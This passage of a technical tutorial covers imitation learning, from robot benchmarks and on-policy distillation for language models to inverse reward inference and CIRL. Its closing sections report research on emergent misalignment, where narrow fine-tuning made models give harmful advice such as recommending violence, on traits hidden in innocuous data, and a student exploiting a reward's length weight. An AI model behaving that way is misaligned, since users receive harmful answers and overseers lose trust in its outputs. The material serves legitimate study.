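| Cloning | 84 → 84 | 99 → 92 | 86 → 100 | 95 → 94 | 94 → 96 |
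| DAgger | 97 → 96 | 119 → 102 | 19 → 101 | 97 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| GAIL | 90 → 100 | 88 → 96 | 101 → 94 | 99 → 85 | 99 → 96 |
| AIRL | 9 → 98 | 99 → 63 | 102 → 92 | 93 → 97 | 28 → 46 |

DAgger now matches the expert on Hopper, and AIRL nearly matches it on Ant. The Ant result suggests that AIRL does not need Fu and colleagues' modified version of that environment. But the environments, settings and experts may all have changed between the two benchmarks, so we do not know why the earlier failures on Hopper and Ant disappeared. AIRL is still weak on Walker and has become unreliable on Half Cheetah, where the standard deviation between runs is 41 percentage points.

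The raw scores behind these percentages changed greatly. On Hopper, DAgger's 442 points counted as 19% in 2022, but 205 points count as 101% in the later benchmark, because the expert-level score fell from 2,631 to about 204. Either the reward changed or the later expert was much worse, and a poor expert may be easier to match.

The later results also contain two inconsistencies. On Half Cheetah, GAIL's 1,595 points count as 96% and DAgger's 1,615 as 102%. The 20-point gap should amount to only about one percentage point, so the two methods were probably not measured against the same expert score. GAIL's interquartile mean over all tasks, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, is 0.957, which lies outside its printed confidence interval of 0.965 to 0.970. Small differences in this benchmark are therefore not a sound basis for choosing a method.

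### Checking an implementation

A similar set of tests can catch errors in a new program before anyone draws conclusions from its scores. The first concerns the demonstrations. If the recording program saved the seed for each episode, the simulator can start from the same state, repeat the recorded actions and compare the results:

```python
import numpy as np

def replay_errors(env, seed, states, actions):
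    s, _ = env.reset(seed=seed)
    errors = [np.abs(s - states[0]).max()]
    for a, expected in zip(actions, states[1:]):
        s, *_ = env.step(a)
        errors.append(np.abs(s - expected).max())
    return errors
```

The list `states` needs one more entry than `actions`, for the state after the last action. In a deterministic simulator, the errors should stay close to zero. If the first error is already large, the seed or environment version is probably wrong. If the error appears after the first action, the actions may be in the wrong units or shifted by one frame. An error that starts tiny and grows slowly usually comes from rounding.

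The actions should go through the training program's normalisation and its inverse before the replay, so that the test also covers these steps. On a real robot arm, the equivalent test is to put the objects back in their recorded positions and see whether the replayed commands complete the task.

The next check is that all episodes have the same length in the demonstrations, training and testing. If lengths vary, the timing of the ending can reveal information about the true reward, and the learner may gain or lose reward just by surviving. The documentation for `imitation` warns against variable-length environments for this reason. Gleave and colleagues turned off early endings for Ant, Hopper and Walker and included the robot's position in the observations. In Gymnasium, `make("Hopper-v5", terminate_when_unhealthy=False)` turns off early endings for Hopper. Scores from this version are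 not comparable with published scores from the standard version.

The programmer then needs to score random actions and the expert with the same evaluation function, in the same version of the environment, to put a learner's raw score in context. On Ant, for instance, AIRL's score of −110 was only 9% of the way from the random score to the expert's. Cloning is also worth running before any other method. If DAgger does much worse than cloning on the same demonstrations, or any learner clearly beats the expert it copies, the programmer should first look for a mistake.

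Each method needs several complete training runs with different seeds. Fifty rollouts of one trained policy measure that policy precisely, but do not show how much the result depends on the starting weights. With n runs, the 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten:

```python
from scipy import stats

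def summarise(scores, random_score, expert_score):
    x = (np.array(scores) - random_score) / (expert_score - random_score)
    t = stats.t.ppf(0.975, len(x) - 1)
    half = t * x.std(ddof=1) / len(x) ** 0.5
    return x.mean(), x.mean() - half, x.mean() + half
```

If five runs have normalised scores of 0.95, 0.97, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.20, the mean is 0.80 and its 95% confidence interval is 0.38 to 1.22. Neither describes any of the runs well. The individual scores show that the method usually works and sometimes fails, so they belong in the results next to the interval.

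If a trusted implementation exists, the programmer can also give it and the new program the same weights and inputs and compare their outputs. Hugging Face tested its version of GR00T N1.7 against NVIDIA's original this way. For the baseline policies in its simulation benchmarks, it reports only smoke tests, which check that a program runs but not that it performs well.

Good benchmark scores can still overstate what a user will achieve. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues note in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that most research chooses settings, such as learning rates, using the true reward, which people who need imitation learning usually don't have. One substitute is the error in predicting held-out expert actions, which has the weaknesses described earlier for choosing checkpoints. Another is the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those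 in the demonstrations, which is roughly the smallest average distance one set of states would have to move to match the other. Unlike the action error, it can detect that a car has left the road, but it requires rollouts and a sensible measure of the distance between two states, which raw camera images don't provide.

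## Demonstrations in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one and appends it. The model is therefore a policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out the correspondence in full:

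| Imitation learning | Language model |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The prompt |
| State | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition | Append the token to the text |
| End of the episode | A special end token, or the length limit |
| Reward | Not given |

If the state is "The color of the sky" and the action is "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is", with probability 1.

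### Fine-tuning as cloning

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing language model to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to y_m, the loss is

−log π_θ(y | x) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before yₜ. This is the log loss of behavioural cloning, with (x, y₍<t₎) as the state and yₜ as the expert's action. Pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage, applies the same loss to whole documents. Zeng and colleagues, in their tutorial on alignment, give the scale for the model Llama 3: more than 15 trillion tokens of text and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The example responses come from people or from a stronger model. In the latter case, researchers speak of distillation from a teacher model into a student.

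Language models are much easier to work with than robots because their transitions are known and deterministic. A program can run the student without a simulator or risk of collision, and it can return to any earlier state by keeping the text. Because actions are discrete, the student can match the expert exactly, whereas a robot arm with continuous commands cannot. The state also contains everything written so far, so the student does not lack memory as a robot policy with two camera frames does. A human author may still know things that the prompt leaves out. Once a model uses tools, such as to run a program's tests, the tool's output becomes part of the next state and the transitions are no longer known.

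### Exposure bias

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. Researchers call this form of distribution shift exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own mistakes. Suppose the model copies 17 as 71 in the second line of a calculation. Its training examples don't show how to continue after such a mistake, so it has not learned to go back and correct the number.

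In the worst case, the total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the response's length, unless the student can represent its teacher's policy, which a small student usually cannot.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation treats exposure bias in the same way as DAgger, with a teacher model as the expert:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The program runs the teacher over this response, which gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
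3. The program updates the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's at those positions.

The loss is

L(θ) = average over t of D(π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎), π_T(· | x, y₍<t₎)), with y drawn from π_θ

where π_T is the teacher and D is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Unlike the original DAgger, the method usually discards each batch of responses after one update, and its labels are whole distributions instead of single actions. Labelling is cheap, because a single pass of the teacher scores every token of a finished response.

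Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, names DAgger as an inspiration. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 that describe on-policy distillation or close variants of it.

A large part of the appeal of on-policy distillation is that it needs less computation than reinforcement learning or further fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab cites the Qwen3 developers' results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised a fine-tuned model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In the lab's own experiment, a student model fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts improved from 60% to 70% after on-policy distillation on about 77,000 more. By extending a trend line well beyond the data, the lab estimates that fine-tuning alone would have needed about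 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach the same score.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward: KL(π_T ‖ π_θ) = Σ π_T log(π_T / π_θ)

reverse: KL(π_θ ‖ π_T) = Σ π_θ log(π_θ / π_T)

Both sums run over the vocabulary, and both are zero only when the distributions are equal. They differ when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%, and the student can only produce one of two distributions:

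| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good options, even though that student picks the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that commits to one good option. Fine-tuning on a teacher's samples minimises forward KL, because its loss differs from KL(π_T ‖ π_θ) only by a constant. On-policy distillation more often uses reverse KL.

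The sketch below shows both losses for models with Hugging Face's interface. It assumes that student and teacher share a vocabulary and that all sequences in a batch have the same length.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def sft_loss(student, text, n):            # n = prompt length
    logits = student(text).logits[:, n-1:-1]
    return F.cross_entropy(logits.flatten(0, 1),
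                           text[:, n:].flatten())

def distil_loss(student, teacher, prompt, eos, max_new=512):
    n = prompt.shape[1]
    with torch.no_grad():
        text = student.generate(
            prompt, do_sample=True, temperature=1.0,
            top_k=0, top_p=1.0, max_new_tokens=max_new)
        t = teacher(text).logits[:, n-1:-1].log_softmax(-1)
    s = student(text).logits[:, n-1:-1].log_softmax(-1)
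    kl = (s.exp() * (s - t)).sum(-1)       # reverse KL
    end = (text[:, n:] == eos).long()
    mask = (end.cumsum(1) - end) == 0      # up to first end token
    return (kl * mask).sum() / mask.sum()
```

The slice is needed because the logits at position n − 1 predict token n. In `sft_loss`, starting the slice one place later would train the model to repeat the token it has just received. Many models come with default sampling settings that cut off unlikely tokens, and text sampled with those settings would no longer follow the student's own distribution. For the forward KL, the marked line becomes `(t.exp() * (t - s)).sum(-1)`.

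For a response of 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, `s` and `t` hold about a billion numbers each, or 4.2 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Programs for long responses therefore often use only the token the student drew. The difference log π_θ(yₜ) − log π_T(yₜ) equals the reverse KL on average, and its negative serves as a reward for reinforcement learning. Single values can be extreme. For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 10⁻⁸, the reward is −17.7.

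Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these outliers in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.3% on three mathematics benchmarks before distillation and 46.8% after the plain method. Limiting extreme rewards raised this to 47.9%. Their full method, which uses the forward KL wherever student and teacher disagree strongly and starts some responses with text from the teacher, reached 49.9%. Using forward KL alone, calculated over only the teacher's most probable tokens, reduced the student's average to 1.4%.

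### Credit for early mistakes

The loss treats each position separately. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this myopic because it ignores how a token affects the text that follows. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student is asked how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher assigns low probabilities to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but the wrong final answer receives almost no penalty because it follows from the text before it.

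A full treatment would charge each token with the later costs too. With cₜ for the difference in log probabilities at step t, the gradient is

Σₜ ∇log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) × Σ₍t′≥t₎ γ^(t′−t) c₍t′₎

and the common method sets γ = 0, which leaves only cₜ. Thinking Machines Lab found no improvement from larger values. DAgger makes the same simplification, and its guarantee holds when the expert can recover cheaply from a mistake.

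### Sharing control with the teacher

A weak student can fail so early in a long task that the teacher mostly labels hopeless situations. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to DAgger's mixture of expert and learner. Its students fix software faults over many turns, each consisting of some reasoning and a command. The program picks the teacher or the student at random for each turn, and trains the student on the teacher's complete turns with the ordinary log loss. This loss requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a commercial model that doesn't return probabilities.

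The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained on 2,338 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults, they solved 27.3% and 29.8% respectively, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% for on-policy distillation, the best of the other methods. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

### Unreliable teachers on long responses

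DAgger assumes that the expert can choose good actions in the states the learner reaches. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ADWIN*, tested this by tracking a teacher model's token probabilities along 2,048 student-written responses. The teacher's probability was spread more widely across tokens further into a response, and the share of responses whose tokens had all been among its top choices fell quickly. The researchers call this a reversed exposure bias, because the teacher has to predict from text it would never have written.

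Greater uncertainty does not prove that the teacher's labels are worse. Stronger evidence comes from leaving the late labels out. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a 30-billion-parameter teacher, and the score is an average over mathematics and programming benchmarks:

| Tokens used from the start of each response | Average score |
|---|---|
| 128 | 32.8% |
| 512 | 39.3% |
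| 1,024 | 40.1% |
| 2,048 | 38.3% |
| Whole response, up to 8,192 | 37.2% |
| ADWIN | 40.3% |

ADWIN chooses the length of the opening during training. It completes a small sample of responses, compares the gradient from the opening tokens with the gradient from the whole response, and picks the shortest opening for which the cosine between the two is at least 0.707. This method used about a quarter of the computation that full responses required. A fixed length of 1,024 tokens did almost as well, so the main benefit of the adaptive rule is that it avoids finding the right length by trial. Liang and colleagues warn that short openings may be unsuitable when the decisive part of a response comes at the end.

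### States only the teacher reaches

On-policy training also has a limitation, because the student gets no labels for approaches it never tries. *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected two fixed sets of partial solutions before training, one from the student's own responses and one from responses steered to follow the teacher's distribution. Across four students, the reverse KL was 1.5 to 2.4 times as large on the teacher's set as on the student's. After 40 steps of on-policy distillation, a 4-billion-parameter student had closed only 15.0% of its gap on the teacher's set.

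CoRD changes the text the student trains on but keeps the same loss. At each position, it combines the student's distribution π_θ and the teacher's distribution π_T into a target distribution q, proportional to π_θ^(1−α) × π_T^α, with α = 0.6. The program keeps the student's token a with probability min(1, q(a)/π_θ(a)), and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under q than under π_θ. For example, if the student's probabilities for three tokens are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the teacher's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.5, then q is 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The program then replaces 29% of the student's tokens. It replaces only the first token, which is more probable under π_θ than under q, and usually substitutes the third, which is the most probable under π_T.

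This raised the share of the gap closed from 15.0% to 21.7%. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.9 to 2.0 points higher than with on-policy distillation for all six students in the main comparison. Inserting teacher tokens at random positions, at about the same rate, closed no more of the 4-billion-parameter student's gap than on-policy distillation had. Li and colleagues succeeded with random mixing, perhaps because their teacher takes over for a whole turn and can change the course of the task, while a single token rarely does.

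One control experiment weakens the general case for training on student-written text. With α = 1, every token follows the teacher's distribution, so the student trains only on teacher-like text. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 22.6% in this setting, compared with 20.7% for on-policy distillation and 22.3% for CoRD's usual setting. Training responses had at most 320 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to compound.

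### Inherited habits

Fine-tuning lets the designer discard bad examples, whereas on-policy distillation passes on whatever the teacher does in the student's states. Yang, Yan and colleagues compared the two in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), using a 2-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, both of which take images and text. For fine-tuning, they kept only the teacher's solutions with correct answers.

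On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, on-policy distillation with 300 questions reached 82.6%. Fine-tuning reached 79.9%, or 81.6% with a better-chosen training length, and needed all 3,000 questions to reach 84.0%. On geometry problems, the teacher failed to finish 22% of its solutions within 1,536 tokens, and the order reversed. The table gives results for 900 training problems:

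| Training | Solutions finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, correct solutions only | 76% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning, finished solutions, right or wrong | 74% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuning, all solutions | 69% | about 44.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions, then on-policy distillation | 62% | 42.2% |

Most of the gap in accuracy came from problems that only one of the two students finished. Removing unfinished solutions recovered nearly all the benefit of the correctness filter, so it mattered mainly that the examples were finished. The result in the last row is the most worrying for practice, because on-policy distillation removed a good habit that the student had already learned.

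The teacher is of little help in the states where the student gets stuck. When it took over at token 256 with 512 more tokens, it finished 16% of the distilled student's failed solutions, compared with about 80% of those the student had finished itself. Part of this difference may be because the failed problems were harder. In a related test, adding the correct answer to the teacher's prompt made it finish fewer solutions. Switching to the forward KL over the full vocabulary, or training only on responses that ended, did not help either. Yang and colleagues have not shown that the teacher causes the failure. To show this, they would need to test a teacher trained to finish from such states. Before distillation, a designer can check how often the teacher finishes a sample of the student's partial responses.

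### Learning a reward from demonstrations: PARED

Fine-tuning and distillation both copy behaviour without stating what is good about it. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, instead infer a reward from demonstrations with a method called PARED, a close relative of GAIL. It treats a whole response as one action and describes it by eight numbers:

- ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, which another language model assigns
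- the shares of five topics, from a statistical model of word use
- the length in tokens.

The discriminator D is a logistic classifier with 44 inputs: the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. Reinforcement learning trains the student to increase the reward, log D, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. During training, the program refits the classifier to the student's recent responses. When every input has the same average for the student and the demonstrations, the best classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere. The method therefore matches feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng's did.

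The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered the same prompts once for adults and once for children, and each audience had its own classifier. A further test used general prompts from the UltraFeedback collection, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. Another language model judged each response against one from the original student. The table gives the share of wins, without ties:

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 examples | Qwen, 500 examples | Gemma, 4,000 examples | Qwen, UltraFeedback, 4,000 examples |
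|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the two ratings as reward | 73.8% | – | 75.9% | – |

The reward can also be used without further training. When PARED's classifier picked the best of 16 responses from a model, its choice beat a random alternative in 58.2% of decided comparisons.

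The classifier's weights belong to named features, so a person can check them for loopholes. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and froze it, its weights on length were positive, and the fine-tuned student learned to exploit them. The student's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1%. When they refitted the classifier, responses stayed near 650 tokens.

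### PARED or fine-tuning?

PARED improved every fine-tuned student in the table without any new demonstrations, which is the best argument for it. It trains on the student's own responses, so it also addresses exposure bias, and it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities or preferences between pairs of responses. Its advantage over fine-tuning was clear with only 500 examples.

However, the gains may not come from better imitation. After fine-tuning, further training with PARED moved the Qwen student's features away from those of the demonstrations, even as its win rate rose. Two of the features are quality ratings from another model, so the reward does not depend on demonstrations alone. On Gemma, using those two ratings directly as the reward worked much better than PARED. Although the paper's title refers to humans, language models wrote all the demonstrations and judged the results.

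PARED also cannot detect differences that its features leave out. A false statement and a true one can have the same topic, length and ratings, whereas the log loss used in fine-tuning depends on every token. Fine-tuning is also simpler because it needs no reinforcement learning, rating model or defence against loopholes. With thousands of good examples, fine-tuning is the sensible first step, and PARED is worth testing as a second step against the plain ratings. With a few hundred, it makes sense to try PARED from the original model too.

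## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about human goals

Copying people avoids the loopholes of hand-written rewards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one such loophole, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt keeps dumping it out to clean it up again.

A faithful imitator also rarely takes actions the expert would avoid. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring actions, including ones no person has thought of, while an imitator chooses each action about as often as the expert would. If the expert would almost never cause a certain accident, neither would a perfect imitator, and nobody has to list the possible accidents in advance. Real imitators are imperfect, though, and one small mistake can take them to states the expert never visits.

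### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps this restraint while it is still learning. Most theory assumes that episodes restart, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Their imitator has only one endless run, and at each step it can ask the expert to act in its place:

1. It starts with a list of candidate policies, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts.
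2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept candidates gives.
4. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the expert.

Suppose the imitator keeps two candidates. One gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

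As long as the expert's true policy is among the kept candidates, the lowest probability they give an action cannot exceed the expert's own, so the imitator never chooses an action that the expert would never take. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true policy stays among the kept candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. They also proved that requests become rarer over time, and that events extremely unlikely under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator.

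In a toy simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agent. It had 531,441 candidate policies and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client left in any of 20 runs. The proven limit is far looser. If all candidates start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps that sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The theorem shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but its limit is too loose to give much idea of how often a real program would need help.

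The guarantee also requires that the list contains the expert's true policy, that α is well below w, and that the world responds the same way whoever acts. Cohen and colleagues concede that the first condition is often unrealistic, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. A program also cannot track a separate weight for every possible neural network. EnsembleDAgger applies a similar idea to a handful of networks, but without the guarantee.

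### Copying mistakes

An imitator is only as safe as its expert. If the expert brakes late when tired, a good clone does too.

Mistakes that vary from person to person are easier to remove than mistakes most people share. Suppose each driver picks the correct one of two turns 70% of the time. A clone that samples from its predicted probabilities is also right 70% of the time, but one that always takes the more probable turn is always right. Choosing the most probable action doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If most travellers leave too late for the airport because they underestimate the journey, the clone will leave too late as well.

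Inferring a reward from demonstrations does not automatically separate a person's goals from their mistakes. Maximum entropy methods model mistakes as random noise around good choices, so they would attribute regular lateness for flights to a dislike of waiting at airports. A program can correct for this lateness only if it can identify it as a mistake.

### Opposite goals that explain the same behaviour

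Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which actions are mistakes. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and limitations and turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

For example, three very different descriptions fit a driver who always takes the paved route:

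| Reward for paved route | Reward for unpaved route | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Chooses the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Chooses the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the paved route whatever the reward |

A robot car that maximised the reward in the second row would always take the unpaved route. Watching the driver in other towns would not show which reward is correct, because minimising −R leads to the same actions as maximising R in every environment. But if the expert is rational, observations in several environments are often enough to identify the reward.

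Preferring the simplest explanation does little to decide between the two descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to this length, so the second description is about as simple as the first.

Descriptions like the one in the third row can even be simpler than the true one. Every description has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and this one contains little else. A realistic description also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that a realistic description is always longer, but they point out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's judgement differs between occasions.

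They answer that the observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about goals and rationality that do not come from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones would rule out the second row. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning already assumes this, but it also assumes an exact formula for how often people choose each option.

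### When the model of human choice is slightly wrong

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much harm a small error in this formula can do. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

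If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can provably be 0.5 or more. Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99 and infers a reward that includes 495 for driving onto a bridge and −500 for leaving it one step later. Discounted to the moment of entry, the penalty is worth −495, so the two cancel and the reward fits the driver's behaviour. If the driver's true discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only −490. A robot that uses the inferred reward with the correct discount factor then gains 5 each time it crosses the bridge, which may be more than it gains by reaching its destination.

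Small errors in the transition probabilities or the observed policy can also distort the inferred reward. Under the maximum entropy model, a driver who takes the paved route on 50.1% of drives prefers it, while one who takes it on 49.9% prefers the other route. The distance measure used to compare rewards ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts these two rewards as opposites even though a wrong choice would make little difference to either driver. The weight on randomness, however, can be wrong by any amount without changing how the inferred reward ranks policies.

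These are worst cases over a very broad set of rewards. In the bridge example, a learner whose reward depended on only a few features, such as travel time and road type, could not represent the large bonus and penalty. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to reduce the error itself: adding known human biases to the model by hand, or learning the model from data. Neither makes the model exact, so a designer should test an inferred reward before letting a machine maximise it.

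### Teaching the machine

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the problem by making the person an active participant. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot learns to satisfy the person's desires rather than adopt them as its own. For example, if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to bring that person coffee.

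The robot's later actions depend on what it has learned, so the person may do better by choosing actions that teach it her goals than by choosing the actions that are best in themselves. In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

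Suppose a person values each paperclip at θ = 0.49 and each staple at 1 − θ = 0.51, and a robot infers θ from what she makes, then makes more items for her. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she would make the two staples.

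Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world with 500 randomly chosen rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Demonstrations designed for teaching also visited other good places, and a robot that learned from them using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning earned more reward.

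A program calculated these teaching demonstrations. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) addresses this difficulty with cognitive science models of how people actually teach.

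Another difficulty is that the best pair of strategies assumes the person and robot can agree in advance on what each action will mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". The game also assumes that the person knows a fixed reward. Even then, the robot needs a model of how the person chooses actions, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains. CIRL's main contribution is to give both the person and the robot a reason to help the robot learn what matters to the person.

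### Narrow examples that change behaviour broadly

So far, the problem has been that demonstrations reveal too little about human goals. Training a language model on a narrow set of examples can also change behaviour that the examples don't show.

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not show the effect. One used secure code, and the other used insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the context of the examples as well as the code.

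The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, comparing training on insecure code with training on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. Misalignment usually appeared late. In 5 of the 7 runs where it occurred, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without a significant loss of alignment.

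Bad advice has a stronger effect than insecure code. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found misalignment after training on wrong advice in eight subjects, with subtle errors causing slightly more than obvious ones. Using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers also caused misalignment, so a model can become misaligned without copying examples.

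Human-written examples can also cause emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on answers from a chemistry forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers led to broad misalignment, but the downvoted ones had a larger effect. In their experiments with bad financial advice, misalignment grew as the training loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule did not separate the two. Early stopping may therefore work less well when the examples are harmful advice.

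Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalisation from the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

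Li and colleagues also found that a model trained on bad medical advice got worse when they removed the internal direction associated with insecure-code misalignment. This is good evidence against a single mechanism for all cases, but it does not rule out the persona explanation for GPT-4o, which they did not test.

Misalignment caused by harmful training data is often easy to repair. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models became clearly misaligned when the harmful training data also included ordinary conversations.

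To detect the problem, a designer has to test the model on subjects its demonstrations did not cover. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) recommend comparing the model with one trained on good answers to the same prompts and scoring different kinds of harm separately. They found that two models can misbehave at nearly the same overall rate but in very different ways.

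### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the examples look harmless, whereas in emergent misalignment a reader can usually see what is wrong with them. A teacher model is told to love cats, then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A student model fine-tuned on these lists becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Schreiber and Goldstein note that misalignment can spread this way too.

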